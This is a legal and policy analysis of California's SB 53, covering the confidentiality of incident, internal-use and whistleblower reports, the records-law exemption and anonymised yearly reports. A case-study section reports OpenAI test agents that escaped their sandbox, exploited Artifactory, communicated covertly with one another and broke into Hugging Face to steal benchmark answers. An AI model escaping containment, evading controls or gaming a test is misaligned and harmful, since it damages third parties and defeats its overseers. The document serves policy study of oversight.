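In its July analysis, the committee said that publishing the assessments would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for the most serious risks, which may emerge well before a company releases a model. In the September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same point about early risks to support sending summaries to OES, but omitted the passage about experts and the public. It listed the move from publication to confidential summaries among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but did not explain why these assessments in particular should be confidential.

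Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. This fits the committee's account, though neither source shows which argument led to this change.

In their letters in the July analysis, industry groups objected to detailed disclosure in general and did not single out internal-use assessments. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and how often it empties the vault. They also wanted to redact confidential or proprietary information beyond trade secrets and cybersecurity details. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that even explaining a redaction could reveal business strategies or weaknesses.

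The bank comparison is persuasive for details of a company's defenses, but the July bill already allowed companies to redact those. It is much less persuasive for an assessment's conclusion, because disclosing that an internal model can evade oversight would not show a thief how to break in.

The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected after the change. In September, they called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from OES. The concern about theft is reasonable, since a single state office would hold several companies' private findings about their most powerful models. The groups also claimed that the Governor's expert working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". But in the passage they quoted, the working group advises disclosing a vulnerability to the companies that can fix it before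 disclosing it more broadly. A confidential summary to a state office is compatible with that advice.

The Secure AI Project and its allies argued in July that companies were managing serious risks with no duty to inform the public about their practices or to report serious incidents. Anthropic wrote in support of the September version and listed the confidential summaries among the things the bill would achieve. Its main argument was that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. That argument supports putting every developer under the same duty, but it does not favor confidentiality over publication.

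None of the supporters' arguments in the September analysis addressed the loss of publication. This is weak evidence that they accepted it, because the committee met six days after the amendments and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### Reports from covered employees

Covered employees do not have to use a particular form or meet a deadline. If they call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, existing law requires the Attorney General to refer the call to the appropriate authority. During the initial review, officials must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer.

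An employee can instead use the anonymous internal process that a large developer must provide. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These reports stay within the company unless someone passes them on.

The September amendments narrowed who can make protected reports. The July version covered board members, as well as contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The final act covers only employees with responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee pointed out that this leaves out auditors and the red-teamers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticized the late changes.

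Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but their reports are not "covered employee reports", so SB 53's rules on sharing and confidentiality do not clearly apply.

### Sharing reports within government

Section 22757.13(e) lets OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The provision still allows them to share a report that carries such risks, and it does not require them to record their reasons, consult the developer or remove sensitive details.

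The act does not require OES to share the incident reports it receives, so OES could learn of a serious incident and tell the Legislature about it only as part of the anonymized totals in its yearly report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The act leaves most decisions about that sorting to OES.

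The risks that officials must consider before sharing a report do not include exposing the employee who made it. The Legislature addressed this risk elsewhere by requiring the Attorney General to omit from the yearly public report anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. In a small safety team, colleagues might be able to tell who wrote a report from its contents alone. The Attorney General should weigh this risk before sharing a report, even though this provision does not require it.

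Internal-use summaries are not on the list of documents that officials may share. This could mean that OES may not share them at all, since the Legislature listed the other two kinds of report and made access to internal-use reports depend on a specific need to know. The provision may also be read as permitting some sharing without prohibiting the rest, in which case a person outside OES could qualify as "personnel" with a need to know. The first interpretation fits the text better for routine sharing, especially with the Legislature or federal agencies.

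It is less clear whether OES can share summaries with the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document". The Attorney General does not receive the summaries, so cannot easily tell whether one is missing or inadequate. Letting OES share them for enforcement would make that penalty more useful, and an official investigating a violation plainly has a need to know. If OES thinks it cannot share a summary, the Attorney General can still demand a copy from the developer, but first needs some reason to ask.

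Suppose a summary reveals that a company has begun internally using a model it considers too dangerous to release. OES would know, and the Governor might find out because OES is part of the Governor's office, but the legislators deciding whether to strengthen SB 53 might not. They would be more likely to hear about the model if it caused a reportable incident, because OES could then share the incident report.

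### Reporting under a federal scheme instead

Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 offer developers another way to meet their incident-reporting duties, in four steps:

1. OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
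2. A developer declares to OES that it intends to comply by following the designated scheme.
3. California treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Failing to meet them violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke it if the scheme no longer qualifies.

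The federal scheme does not have to require reports to California. A developer could report an incident to a federal agency and send OES nothing beyond its original declaration. OES would then depend on the agency to pass the information on, and it could not count the incident in its yearly report unless it had reviewed a report about it.

The route also makes voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose to follow it, since breaching a designated guidance document then violates California law. A large developer that failed to report an incident under the scheme would probably face the same civil penalty as for failing to report to OES. It is less clear that a smaller breach, such as omitting a detail that only the federal document requires, would carry a penalty.

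A large developer that declares it will follow a federal scheme would still have to send internal-use summaries and publish its framework and transparency reports. The scheme would replace only the duties in section 22757.13, and the duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12.

The committee thought this route might help create a national reporting standard. That would be useful to companies, which now face separate laws in California, New York and Illinois, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. But OES can designate only federal schemes, so a report filed in New York does not count as one filed in California.

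OES does not appear to have designated any federal scheme. Its reporting page names none, and in November 2026 the Governor of California criticized the federal government for failing to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight". The Governor's proposal to expand incident reporting could make it harder for a federal scheme to qualify, because the scheme would have to match any stricter reporting rules California enacted in this section.

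## Requesting records from the state

A person can request records from a state agency under the California Public Records Act without giving a reason. SB 53 exempts the confidential reports, but the exemption may not cover related records that OES and the Attorney General hold, such as letters, policies and emails.

### How a request works

A state record is open to the public unless the agency can show that an exemption applies. Voters strengthened this presumption in 2004 by adding a right of access to Article I, section 3 of the California Constitution. Courts must now interpret laws broadly if they further access and narrowly if they limit it. In *Sierra Club v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to an unclear exemption for computer software and held that the exemption did not cover a county's digital map data.

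The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021) renumbered the whole act from 1 January 2023. It was not meant to change its substance, so older court decisions still apply, although they cite the old section numbers.

| What the requester can expect | Current Government Code section | Former section |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the parts of a record that are not exempt | 7922.525(b) | 6253(a) |
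| A decision within 10 days, or up to 24 in unusual circumstances | 7922.535 | 6253(c) |
| Help with framing the request | 7922.600 | 6253.1 |
| A written denial | 7922.540 | 6253(d), 6255(b) |
| A justification for anything withheld | 7922.000 | 6255(a) |
| Review by a court | 7923.000, 7923.100 to 7923.110 | 6258, 6259 |
| Attorney's fees for a successful requester | 7923.115 | 6259(d) |

The 10-day limit applies to the agency's decision on a request. A state appeals court held in *Motorola v. Department of General Services* (1997) that the act sets no deadline for producing the records, according to the First Amendment Coalition, a California open-government group. The agency only has to estimate when it will produce them. Since January 2026, a cyberattack that locks an agency out of its own systems has counted as an unusual circumstance that gives the agency extra time, but only until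 it regains access, according to the law firm BBK's *California Advanced Records Center Updates*.

Public.Law's *Government Code section 7922.540* requires a denial to give the name and position of each person responsible for it. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court declined to require agencies to list the withheld records when they deny a request, so a requester starts with less information than a federal Vaughn index would provide.

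The requester can then petition a superior court without appealing to the agency first. The judge can often read the disputed records in private. If the requester wins, the agency must pay the requester's attorney's fees. A requester who loses pays the agency's fees only if the case was clearly frivolous.

### What the exemption covers

Section 22757.13(f) exempts three kinds of report from public records requests: reports of critical safety incidents submitted to OES, reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and covered employee reports. OES does not have to show that releasing a particular report would do harm, or weigh that harm against the public's interest in reading it. The exemption has no expiry date, so these reports stay exempt unless the Legislature changes the law.

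According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, these reports are "exempt from the California Public Records Act", not just from disclosure under it. The duty to release the harmless parts of a record comes from that act, so if the whole report is outside it, OES does not have to release even the date of the incident.

The exemption probably covers whole reports, not just the dangerous details in them. A requester could argue for limiting it to those details under the constitutional rule of narrow reading, but that rule helps courts interpret unclear wording, and the exemption plainly applies to "a report". Elsewhere in the same section, the Legislature told OES to leave certain "information" out of its yearly report, so it could have exempted only certain information here too.

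The narrow reading is more useful for deciding whether a record is one of the three exempt kinds. The first kind is a report "of a critical safety incident", a term the law defines. If a company tells OES about an event outside that definition, its message is arguably not exempt.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face could raise this question. Pho reported in Mission Local that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI had told Bloomberg that it was in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities about the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If OES was one of those authorities, Snow's statement would make it harder for the agency to claim that OpenAI's messages were exempt incident reports.

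OES could answer that the exemption should cover anything someone submits as an incident report. Otherwise, a cautious developer that reported a borderline event would have less protection than one that reported a clear disaster. That is a sensible policy, but it reads the exemption more broadly than its wording suggests, and a court could accept or reject it.

The exemption for employee reports covers those made to the Attorney General, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained. A report that stays inside the company is not a state record, so nobody can request it under the California Public Records Act.

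### Whether the findings justify closing whole reports

The 2004 constitutional amendment also requires findings for a new limit on access. Legislators must therefore give a public reason for secrecy, and courts can compare the exemption with that reason.

In section 6 of SB 53, the California Legislature named two dangers, one to public safety and one to the response to an incident. Both are good reasons to withhold some details. For example, an account of how a model escaped monitoring might help someone make another model do the same. But each incident report also includes a date and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use, and disclosing these would rarely endanger anyone.

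Disclosure can no longer compromise the response to an incident once that response is over, but the exemption continues. The concern about compromising a response also has little to do with most internal-use summaries, which describe risks rather than incidents. The most obvious reason to keep covered employee reports secret is to protect the employee from retaliation, but the findings do not mention this reason.

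There are practical arguments for exempting whole reports. An official who edits a report for release might miss a detail that a skilled attacker would recognize, and readers could combine harmless-looking details from several reports to infer sensitive information. California already lets agencies withhold other whole classes of records, including many police investigation files. The state constitution requires findings to support an exemption but does not expressly require the exemption to be as narrow as possible.

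A court would probably accept section 6, because judges tend to defer to legislative findings and it is unsettled what happens to an exemption whose findings are inadequate. As a matter of policy, though, the findings support a narrower rule than the act's. They justify withholding dangerous details, but not requiring OES to withhold the rest of each report forever.

### Whether OES may release a report anyway

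An exemption from the Public Records Act usually allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid its release. In the main list of exemptions, the California Legislature wrote that the act "does not require the disclosure" of certain records. Under this approach, OES could publish an exempt incident report if it thought the public needed to see it, for example because criminals were already using the same method of attack.

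By contrast, OES almost certainly must withhold internal-use summaries, because developers submit them "confidentially" and giving them to anyone who asks would break the need-to-know rule. It arguably must also withhold incident reports about internal use.

The reporting page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" both kinds of report, although SB 53 does not use the word "confidentially" for incident reports. A California appeals court held in *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983) that an agency cannot make a public record secret just by promising confidentiality. The promise could still matter if a report contains trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets that a company had submitted under a government guarantee of confidentiality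 could be a taking of its property.

OES could also rely on section 8586.5 of the Government Code, which governs the cybersecurity center that receives SB 53 reports. The text in Counsel Stack provides that OES records "shall not be disclosed to the public" if they are exempt "under express provisions of the California Public Records Act". Taken alone, this might bar OES from releasing any incident report.

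That reading has two problems. The provision is part of a subdivision about a playbook for sharing information on AI and cybersecurity threats, so it probably concerns records connected with the playbook. SB 53's exemption is also in a different code from the Public Records Act, though OES could reply that the Act recognizes exemptions in other state laws through section 7927.705. OES is probably allowed to release an ordinary incident report, but it has a respectable argument that it is not.

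The exemption alone does not prohibit the Attorney General from releasing a covered employee's report. But the Attorney General is very unlikely to release one voluntarily, because hotline calls are confidential during the initial review and publishing a report could expose the employee who made it.

### Suits to stop a release

The difference between "may withhold" and "must withhold" also determines whether a developer can stop OES from releasing a record. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a school district planned to release records of its investigation into a complaint that a teacher had sexually harassed a student. The teacher sued to stop the release. A California appeals court allowed such suits, now called reverse-CPRA actions, but ruled that the district had to release the records.

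A company that sues to stop the state from releasing a record must show that the law prohibits disclosure, not just that the agency could have chosen to withhold the record. A developer would therefore have a strong case against the release of an internal-use summary. To stop the release of an ordinary incident report, it would need to rely on another law, most likely trade-secret protection.

Trade-secret claims can fail in these suits too. In *Amgen v. California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020), a drug company tried to stop an agency from releasing a notice of price increases. It lost on appeal because it had already sent the notice to more than 170 purchasers without requiring them to keep it secret. A developer that has told its customers about an incident could face the same problem.

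A company can delay a release for months by suing to block it in a reverse-CPRA action, even if it loses. A requester who joins the case to defend disclosure cannot recover attorney's fees under the Public Records Act, but may be able to recover them from the company under California's separate rule for suits that serve the public interest.

### Records at the edge of the exemption

The table applies the exemption to records that OES or other public bodies might hold. No court appears to have interpreted this exemption, so the confidence ratings are judgments based on the statutory text and related cases.

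| Record | Does SB 53's exemption apply? | Strongest other ground for withholding | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour warning given only to the police | No | Investigations | The police withhold the warning but release basic facts | Fairly high |
| Letter setting a schedule for internal-use summaries | Probably not | Trade secrets, or the need-to-know rule | Release, perhaps with redactions | Moderate |
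| Number of reports received | No | General public-interest test | Release of totals | Fairly high |
| Final guidance and procedures | No | Security procedures | Release without security details | High |
| Emails about a report | Only for the attached report and probably for passages copied from it | General public-interest test, trade secrets or legal advice | Partial release | Low |
| Copy sent to the Legislature | Not directly | The Legislature's own records law | Refusal | Fairly high |
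| Copy sent to a federal agency | No | Federal exemptions for business secrets and law enforcement | Refusal, or heavy redaction | Fairly high |
| Message about an event that is not a critical safety incident | Arguably not | Trade secrets or the general public-interest test | Partial release | Low |

The exemption covers only incident reports submitted to OES, so it does not protect a 24-hour warning that a developer gives to the police. Section 7923.600 lets the police withhold records of complaints and investigations, but they must still release certain facts about an incident unless doing so would endanger someone involved or the investigation. This duty was in former section 6254(f) (California Legislature, 2013) and is now in sections 7923.605 to 7923.625. The public could therefore learn more about an emergency reported to the police than about a less urgent incident reported only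 to OES.

The investigations exemption also names OES and the Attorney General. The court in *Haynie* limited it to investigations into whether someone has broken or may break the law, so it would cover the Attorney General's investigation of the OpenAI hack. It may not cover an OES review meant to understand a danger, because OES does not enforce SB 53. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that the protection for investigatory files continues after the investigation ends.

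A letter setting a reporting schedule contains dates rather than an assessment of risk. OES could call the letter a report "related to internal use" and apply the need-to-know rule, but a schedule would not ordinarily be called a report. Because OES is part of the Governor's office, it could also cite section 7928.000, which exempts correspondence with the Governor and employees of that office. That argument would exempt much of what outsiders write to a large state agency, so a court that reads exemptions narrowly should be reluctant to accept it.

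Counts are easier to obtain if OES already has a record that contains them. An agency generally does not have to write a new document to answer a question, though it may have to extract data from a computer system if the requester pays for the work. OES might refuse a detailed breakdown under the general public-interest test, which allows withholding only when the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the interest in disclosure (Counsel Stack, *California § 7922.000*). A figure showing one deception incident in a particular week could identify the company, but a yearly total probably would not.

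Emails are the least predictable because one message can contain both exempt and ordinary material. OES should usually release a cover note even if it withholds the attached report. It may withhold candid policy discussions under the general test. The California Supreme Court let the Governor withhold his calendars under that test in *Times Mirror v. Superior Court* (1991). Staff cannot avoid the act by using private accounts, because the court held in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017) that officials' work messages on those accounts may be public records.

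Some emails and warnings may also contain technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers involved. According to a California Legislature bill about OES's cybersecurity center, a 2015 federal law exempts cyber-threat information from state records laws if it was shared with a state under that federal law. Congress gave the law an expiry date, so a requester should check whether it was in force when the company shared the information.

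The Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, as the First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023) explains. The Legislative Open Records Act covers legislative records instead. It lets the Legislature withhold correspondence with individual members and records that other state laws exempt, so it is unlikely to provide a way around SB 53's exemption. Federal agencies answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. California's exemption does not bind them, but they can withhold confidential business information and many law-enforcement records.

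OES cannot give an exempt record to one journalist and refuse it to everyone else. Under *California § 7921.505* (Counsel Stack), an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public waives the listed exemptions. SB 53's exemption is not on the main list, but the section also covers similar provisions of law. Sharing a record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential does not waive the exemption.

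### A worked request

No request for these reports, denial or lawsuit over them appears to have become public so far. The following request is invented, though the hack it mentions is real. Suppose a journalist writes to OES on 7 December 2026:

> Please send me every critical safety incident report and internal-use summary that AI developers have submitted to your office since 1 January 2026.

OES will refuse, and section 22757.13(f) is all it needs to cite. The journalist could instead send this:

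> For the period from 1 January to 30 November 2026, please send me:
>
> 1. records sufficient to show how many critical safety incident reports and how many internal-use summaries your office received;
> 2. letters in which developers set or changed a schedule for internal-use summaries under section 22757.12(d);
> 3. your final policies and instructions for reviewing, storing and sharing these reports;
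> 4. records sufficient to show the date and recipient of each incident report you sent to another public body;
> 5. emails containing the words "Hugging Face" that Deputy Director Jonathan Snow sent or received between 16 July and 10 August 2026.
>
> I am not asking for any report that is exempt under Business and Professions Code section 22757.13(f). If part of a record is exempt, please release the rest and identify the exemption. If this request is unclear or too broad, please help me narrow it, as section 7922.600 requires.

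The phrase "records sufficient to show" lets OES provide one log or spreadsheet instead of searching for every document that mentions a number. Naming one official, a short period and a search term makes the email request manageable. If OES received the new request on 7 December, it would have to decide by 17 December, or by 31 December if it used the full extension.

| Item | Likely reply | What the journalist can do next |
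|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts | OES gives totals, or points to the yearly report due from 1 January 2027 | Explain that the yearly report does not have to count internal-use summaries, and ask again for that number |
| 2. Schedule letters | OES releases them with redactions, or withholds them as related to internal use | Offer to accept only the company names and dates |
| 3. Policies | OES releases most of the text and removes security details | Ask which exemption covers each removal |
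| 4. Transfers | OES gives dates and recipients, or claims that they could reveal an investigation | Ask for the total number of transfers |
| 5. Emails | OES takes longer and releases a few messages with large redactions | Ask for the cover notes and any final decision first |

If OES refuses to release anything, the schedule letters are probably the best item to take to court. There should be few of them, a judge could read them quickly in private, and the main dispute would be whether a timetable is a "report". The emails would be a worse choice because OES could claim several exemptions for different sentences.

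If the journalist won, the public could learn from the letters which companies had chosen their own schedules and how long they planned to go between summaries, but not what any company had found.

Someone whose request for incident information is refused can still consult the yearly report and compare its totals with any counts that OES releases.

### The arguments over the exemption

The exemption lets OES tell a company in advance that the public cannot obtain its report through a records request. OES could not be sure of this under the general public-interest test, because a judge might weigh the interests differently years later. A developer that feared publication might give only the minimum needed for the four required fields. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in their Carnegie report that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents,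 and supporters can defend the exemption as a way to do that.

It also spares OES from defending each redaction against requesters who may have more time than its staff. Some requesters could be competitors or attackers, since agencies generally cannot demand a reason for a request or refuse one because they distrust the person asking.

Open-government groups, by contrast, presume that records should be open. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) argues in its guide to California law that the 2004 amendment leaves no doubt about the importance of access. It argues that courts should now give most interests in secrecy less weight against disclosure, because those interests have no constitutional status of their own. The guide covers public records generally, and neither RCFP nor the First Amendment Coalition appears to have campaigned specifically against SB 53's exemption.

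RCFP's argument is strongest for records at the edge of the exemption, such as emails, where OES may have to apply the general balancing test. It has less effect on the reports themselves, because the Legislature removed that test for them. Open-government advocates object mainly to this removal, because OES never has to explain why the public cannot see a particular report, however old or harmless.

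Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Mission Local reported that at the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that didn't disclose it. Without the exemption, incidents that companies never report would still be hidden, but the public could see which companies had filed reports.

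The exemption could also affect people harmed in an incident. *Public Records Requests in Tort Litigation* (Joens, Joens and Joens, 2024) describes agencies refusing to give families basic reports, such as traffic collision reports, after fatal accidents, and argues that the Public Records Act requires agencies to release them. A family whose relative died in an AI incident could not use the act to obtain the report that the developer sent to OES. It might have to sue the company and seek the information through discovery.

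The case for secrecy is strongest for internal-use summaries and anything that could identify an employee who reported a concern, and weakest for the date and general type of an incident after the danger has passed. The Legislature could make those last two facts public after a fixed period and keep the technical account confidential. OES could then still promise developers confidentiality for the details most likely to cause harm.

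## What the public learns, and whether confidentiality improves reporting

Instead of the confidential filings, the public will get yearly reports, due from 1 January 2027, that can contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Because California has so few frontier developers, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and the Attorney General may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company a filing came from.

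### What the yearly reports must leave out

OES must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from publishing. The Attorney General must omit the same information and anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. These requirements appear in AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

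These grounds closely match those on which developers may redact their own documents. But a developer that redacts its framework has to describe and justify the redaction, and the agencies have no such duty. If the OES report is short, readers may be unable to tell whether there was little to report or OES left a lot out.

The act also sets no clear minimum for what OES must publish. OES could arguably comply by publishing a few totals, since the act does not require it to explain what caused the incidents, what other developers could learn from them, or how the state responded. Each report covers incidents that OES has reviewed since the previous one, so an incident that a developer reports in December may not appear until the following year's edition.

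### Why anonymity is hard with five companies

Suppose the act covers five developers, A to E, and OES reviewed two incidents this year. Company A has announced that a model it sells deceived its engineers. The other incident involved an unreleased model at Company C, which has reported it only to OES. The table shows how each extra detail in the yearly report would help readers narrow down which company had the second incident.

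| OES publishes | What a reader can infer | Companies that could have had the second incident |
|---|---|---|
| "We reviewed two incidents." | One incident is not yet public. | All five, because A could have had both |
| "They occurred at two developers." | The second incident was not at A. | B, C, D and E |
| "One involved an unreleased model." | A's model was on sale, so the unreleased model belongs to the second company. | B and C, if D and E are known to have had no unreleased models |
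| "Both occurred before October." | B is known to have started using its unreleased model in October. | C |

If a reader treats all the remaining companies as equally likely, the probability that it was C rises from 20% to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. None of the four sentences names a company or would identify C by itself. Company B could identify C one step earlier than the public, because it knows the incident was not its own.

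To keep C anonymous, OES would have to leave out the number of developers, the model's release status and the dates. Even publishing the total of two carries some risk, because a journalist could ask B, C, D and E whether they had reported an incident. The three that had not would have good reason to say no, and C's refusal to comment would then stand out.

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by suppressing small numbers. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, generally does not publish counts of one to ten patients. Under a similar rule, OES could report only that it had reviewed "between one and ten incidents". Readers who already knew about Company A's incident could not tell from this whether there had been another.

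The act does not define "anonymized", so OES has to decide how much protection the word requires. A sensible reading would bar OES from naming a company or giving details that easily identify one, but would not require it to prevent every possible inference about which company was involved. OES could then publish the total and the category of each incident, and save more detailed statistics for a report covering several years. It would also need to check each report against earlier ones, because a reader can sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtracting one published total from another.

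The Attorney General has a harder task, because an employer may be able to identify who made a complaint from its subject alone, so the office should usually leave out the subject, even when the public could not identify the employee from it.

### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This has been the most important test so far of SB 53's incident rules, which did not require the break-in to be reported.

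OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the test has 898 tasks based on real weaknesses. The agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. The company had placed the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model accounted for most of the activity.

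Before the breach, the agents had misused the same software, a tool called Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own network to store software components.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use Artifactory in an unexpected way to communicate with one another. |
| Early July | Agents compromise Artifactory and cause an outage. |
| July | Agents exploit a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. They also use login details that other organizations had accidentally exposed. |
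| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents but does not know which model was behind it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible. |
| 10 August | An OES official tells an Assembly hearing that the breach was below the reporting threshold. |
| Late August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 and publishes its technical report. |

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several of these warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' behavior as unsafe.

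The state's view that the breach was not reportable is easy to understand for three of the four categories of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the same loss of control would have been reportable.

The deception category is harder to decide. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception of the developer. Still, breaking through a barrier is not necessarily a "deceptive technique". Even if it were, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's reading is reasonable, though another official could have reached a different conclusion about a model that escaped its developer's network and attacked a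 third party.

The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered the breach, because it would have required developers to report within 72 hours certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if nobody had been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original.

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of its breach of another American company, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organization GovAI. California's own law did not require OpenAI, a California company, to report the breach.

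### Unreported incidents and unreadable reports

Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By November, the Governor of California was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

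GovAI points out that the public learned of these incidents from AI companies, the victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, not from mandatory reporting. The known incidents are therefore a biased sample, since an incident becomes known if the victim notices it, an outsider discovers it, or the developer decides to disclose it. If agents enter the systems of a company with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face's, the agents' developer may be the only one who knows.

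Many serious incidents fall outside SB 53's reporting requirement, and the public cannot read the reports that developers do have to file. The table shows how changing each rule would have affected what people learned from the state about the Hugging Face breach.

| Rules in force | What OES would have had to receive | What the public could have obtained from the state |
|---|---|---|
| The current act | Nothing | Nothing about the breach |
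| A wider definition of a reportable incident | A report within 15 days | One more incident in the yearly total |
| No exemption from the Public Records Act | Nothing | Nothing, unless OpenAI had reported voluntarily |
| Both changes | A report within 15 days | The report, minus anything that another exemption covered |

Secrecy therefore does not explain why the state had nothing to tell the public about this breach. The exemption would matter more if California widened the reporting duty, because OES would then hold useful information that it would not have to release.

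The yearly report could also mislead people even if it is accurate. If no event in 2026 met the statutory definition, OES could correctly report zero critical safety incidents in a year when AI agents repeatedly broke into other organizations' systems. OES could avoid this by explaining the threshold and listing well-known events that fell below it. The act does not require such an explanation, but it does not appear to prohibit one based on public information.

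Even a report the public can read might not explain much. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep particular evidence. The four fields SB 53 requires would not have obliged OpenAI to mention what its agents had done in May and early July.

### Evidence from other fields

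Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will report more fully if the public cannot read what they write. SB 53 is too new to test this, so the best available evidence comes from older reporting systems.

Researchers have found it useful to compare AI with these fields, though the similarity is not obvious. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents, because an event that could have caused harm can reveal a danger before anyone suffers from it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security.

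**Aviation.** NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning those at other airlines. Six weeks after the near miss, a TWA airliner hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

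Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database, and alerts the industry to urgent hazards. It has received more than two million reports in total, and about 100,000 a year in recent years.

The arrangement offers pilots protection from some penalties as well as confidentiality. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, will usually not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. Who collects the reports also matters. The FAA first tried collecting them itself, but many people distrusted a program run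 by the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over.

This history is good evidence that people will admit mistakes in large numbers when they have confidentiality, limited immunity and a recipient they trust. It does not show how many would report with confidentiality alone, which is much closer to what SB 53 offers. Like NASA, OES does not enforce the law, but it can probably pass an incident report to the Attorney General, and the act gives the developer no immunity for what the report reveals.

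NASA can also publish detailed accounts because hundreds of thousands of people could have written them. A description of a frontier model's escape might narrow the source to one of five companies, even if OES removed the name.

**Medical devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report well-known device problems in periodic summaries instead of filing a separate report for each event. It wanted to spare itself and the companies from processing many similar reports. The FDA put the separate reports in a public database, but not the summaries.

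In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had used the program to report at least 1.1 million events since 2016. The best-known example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue during operations. In 2016, one manufacturer's public reports showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving its staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public system. A surgeon who searched the public database would have thought that failures were rare.

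The FDA ended the program that year and released data on more than five million past events. It replaced the hidden summaries with public malfunction summaries under a new program, and in 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers.

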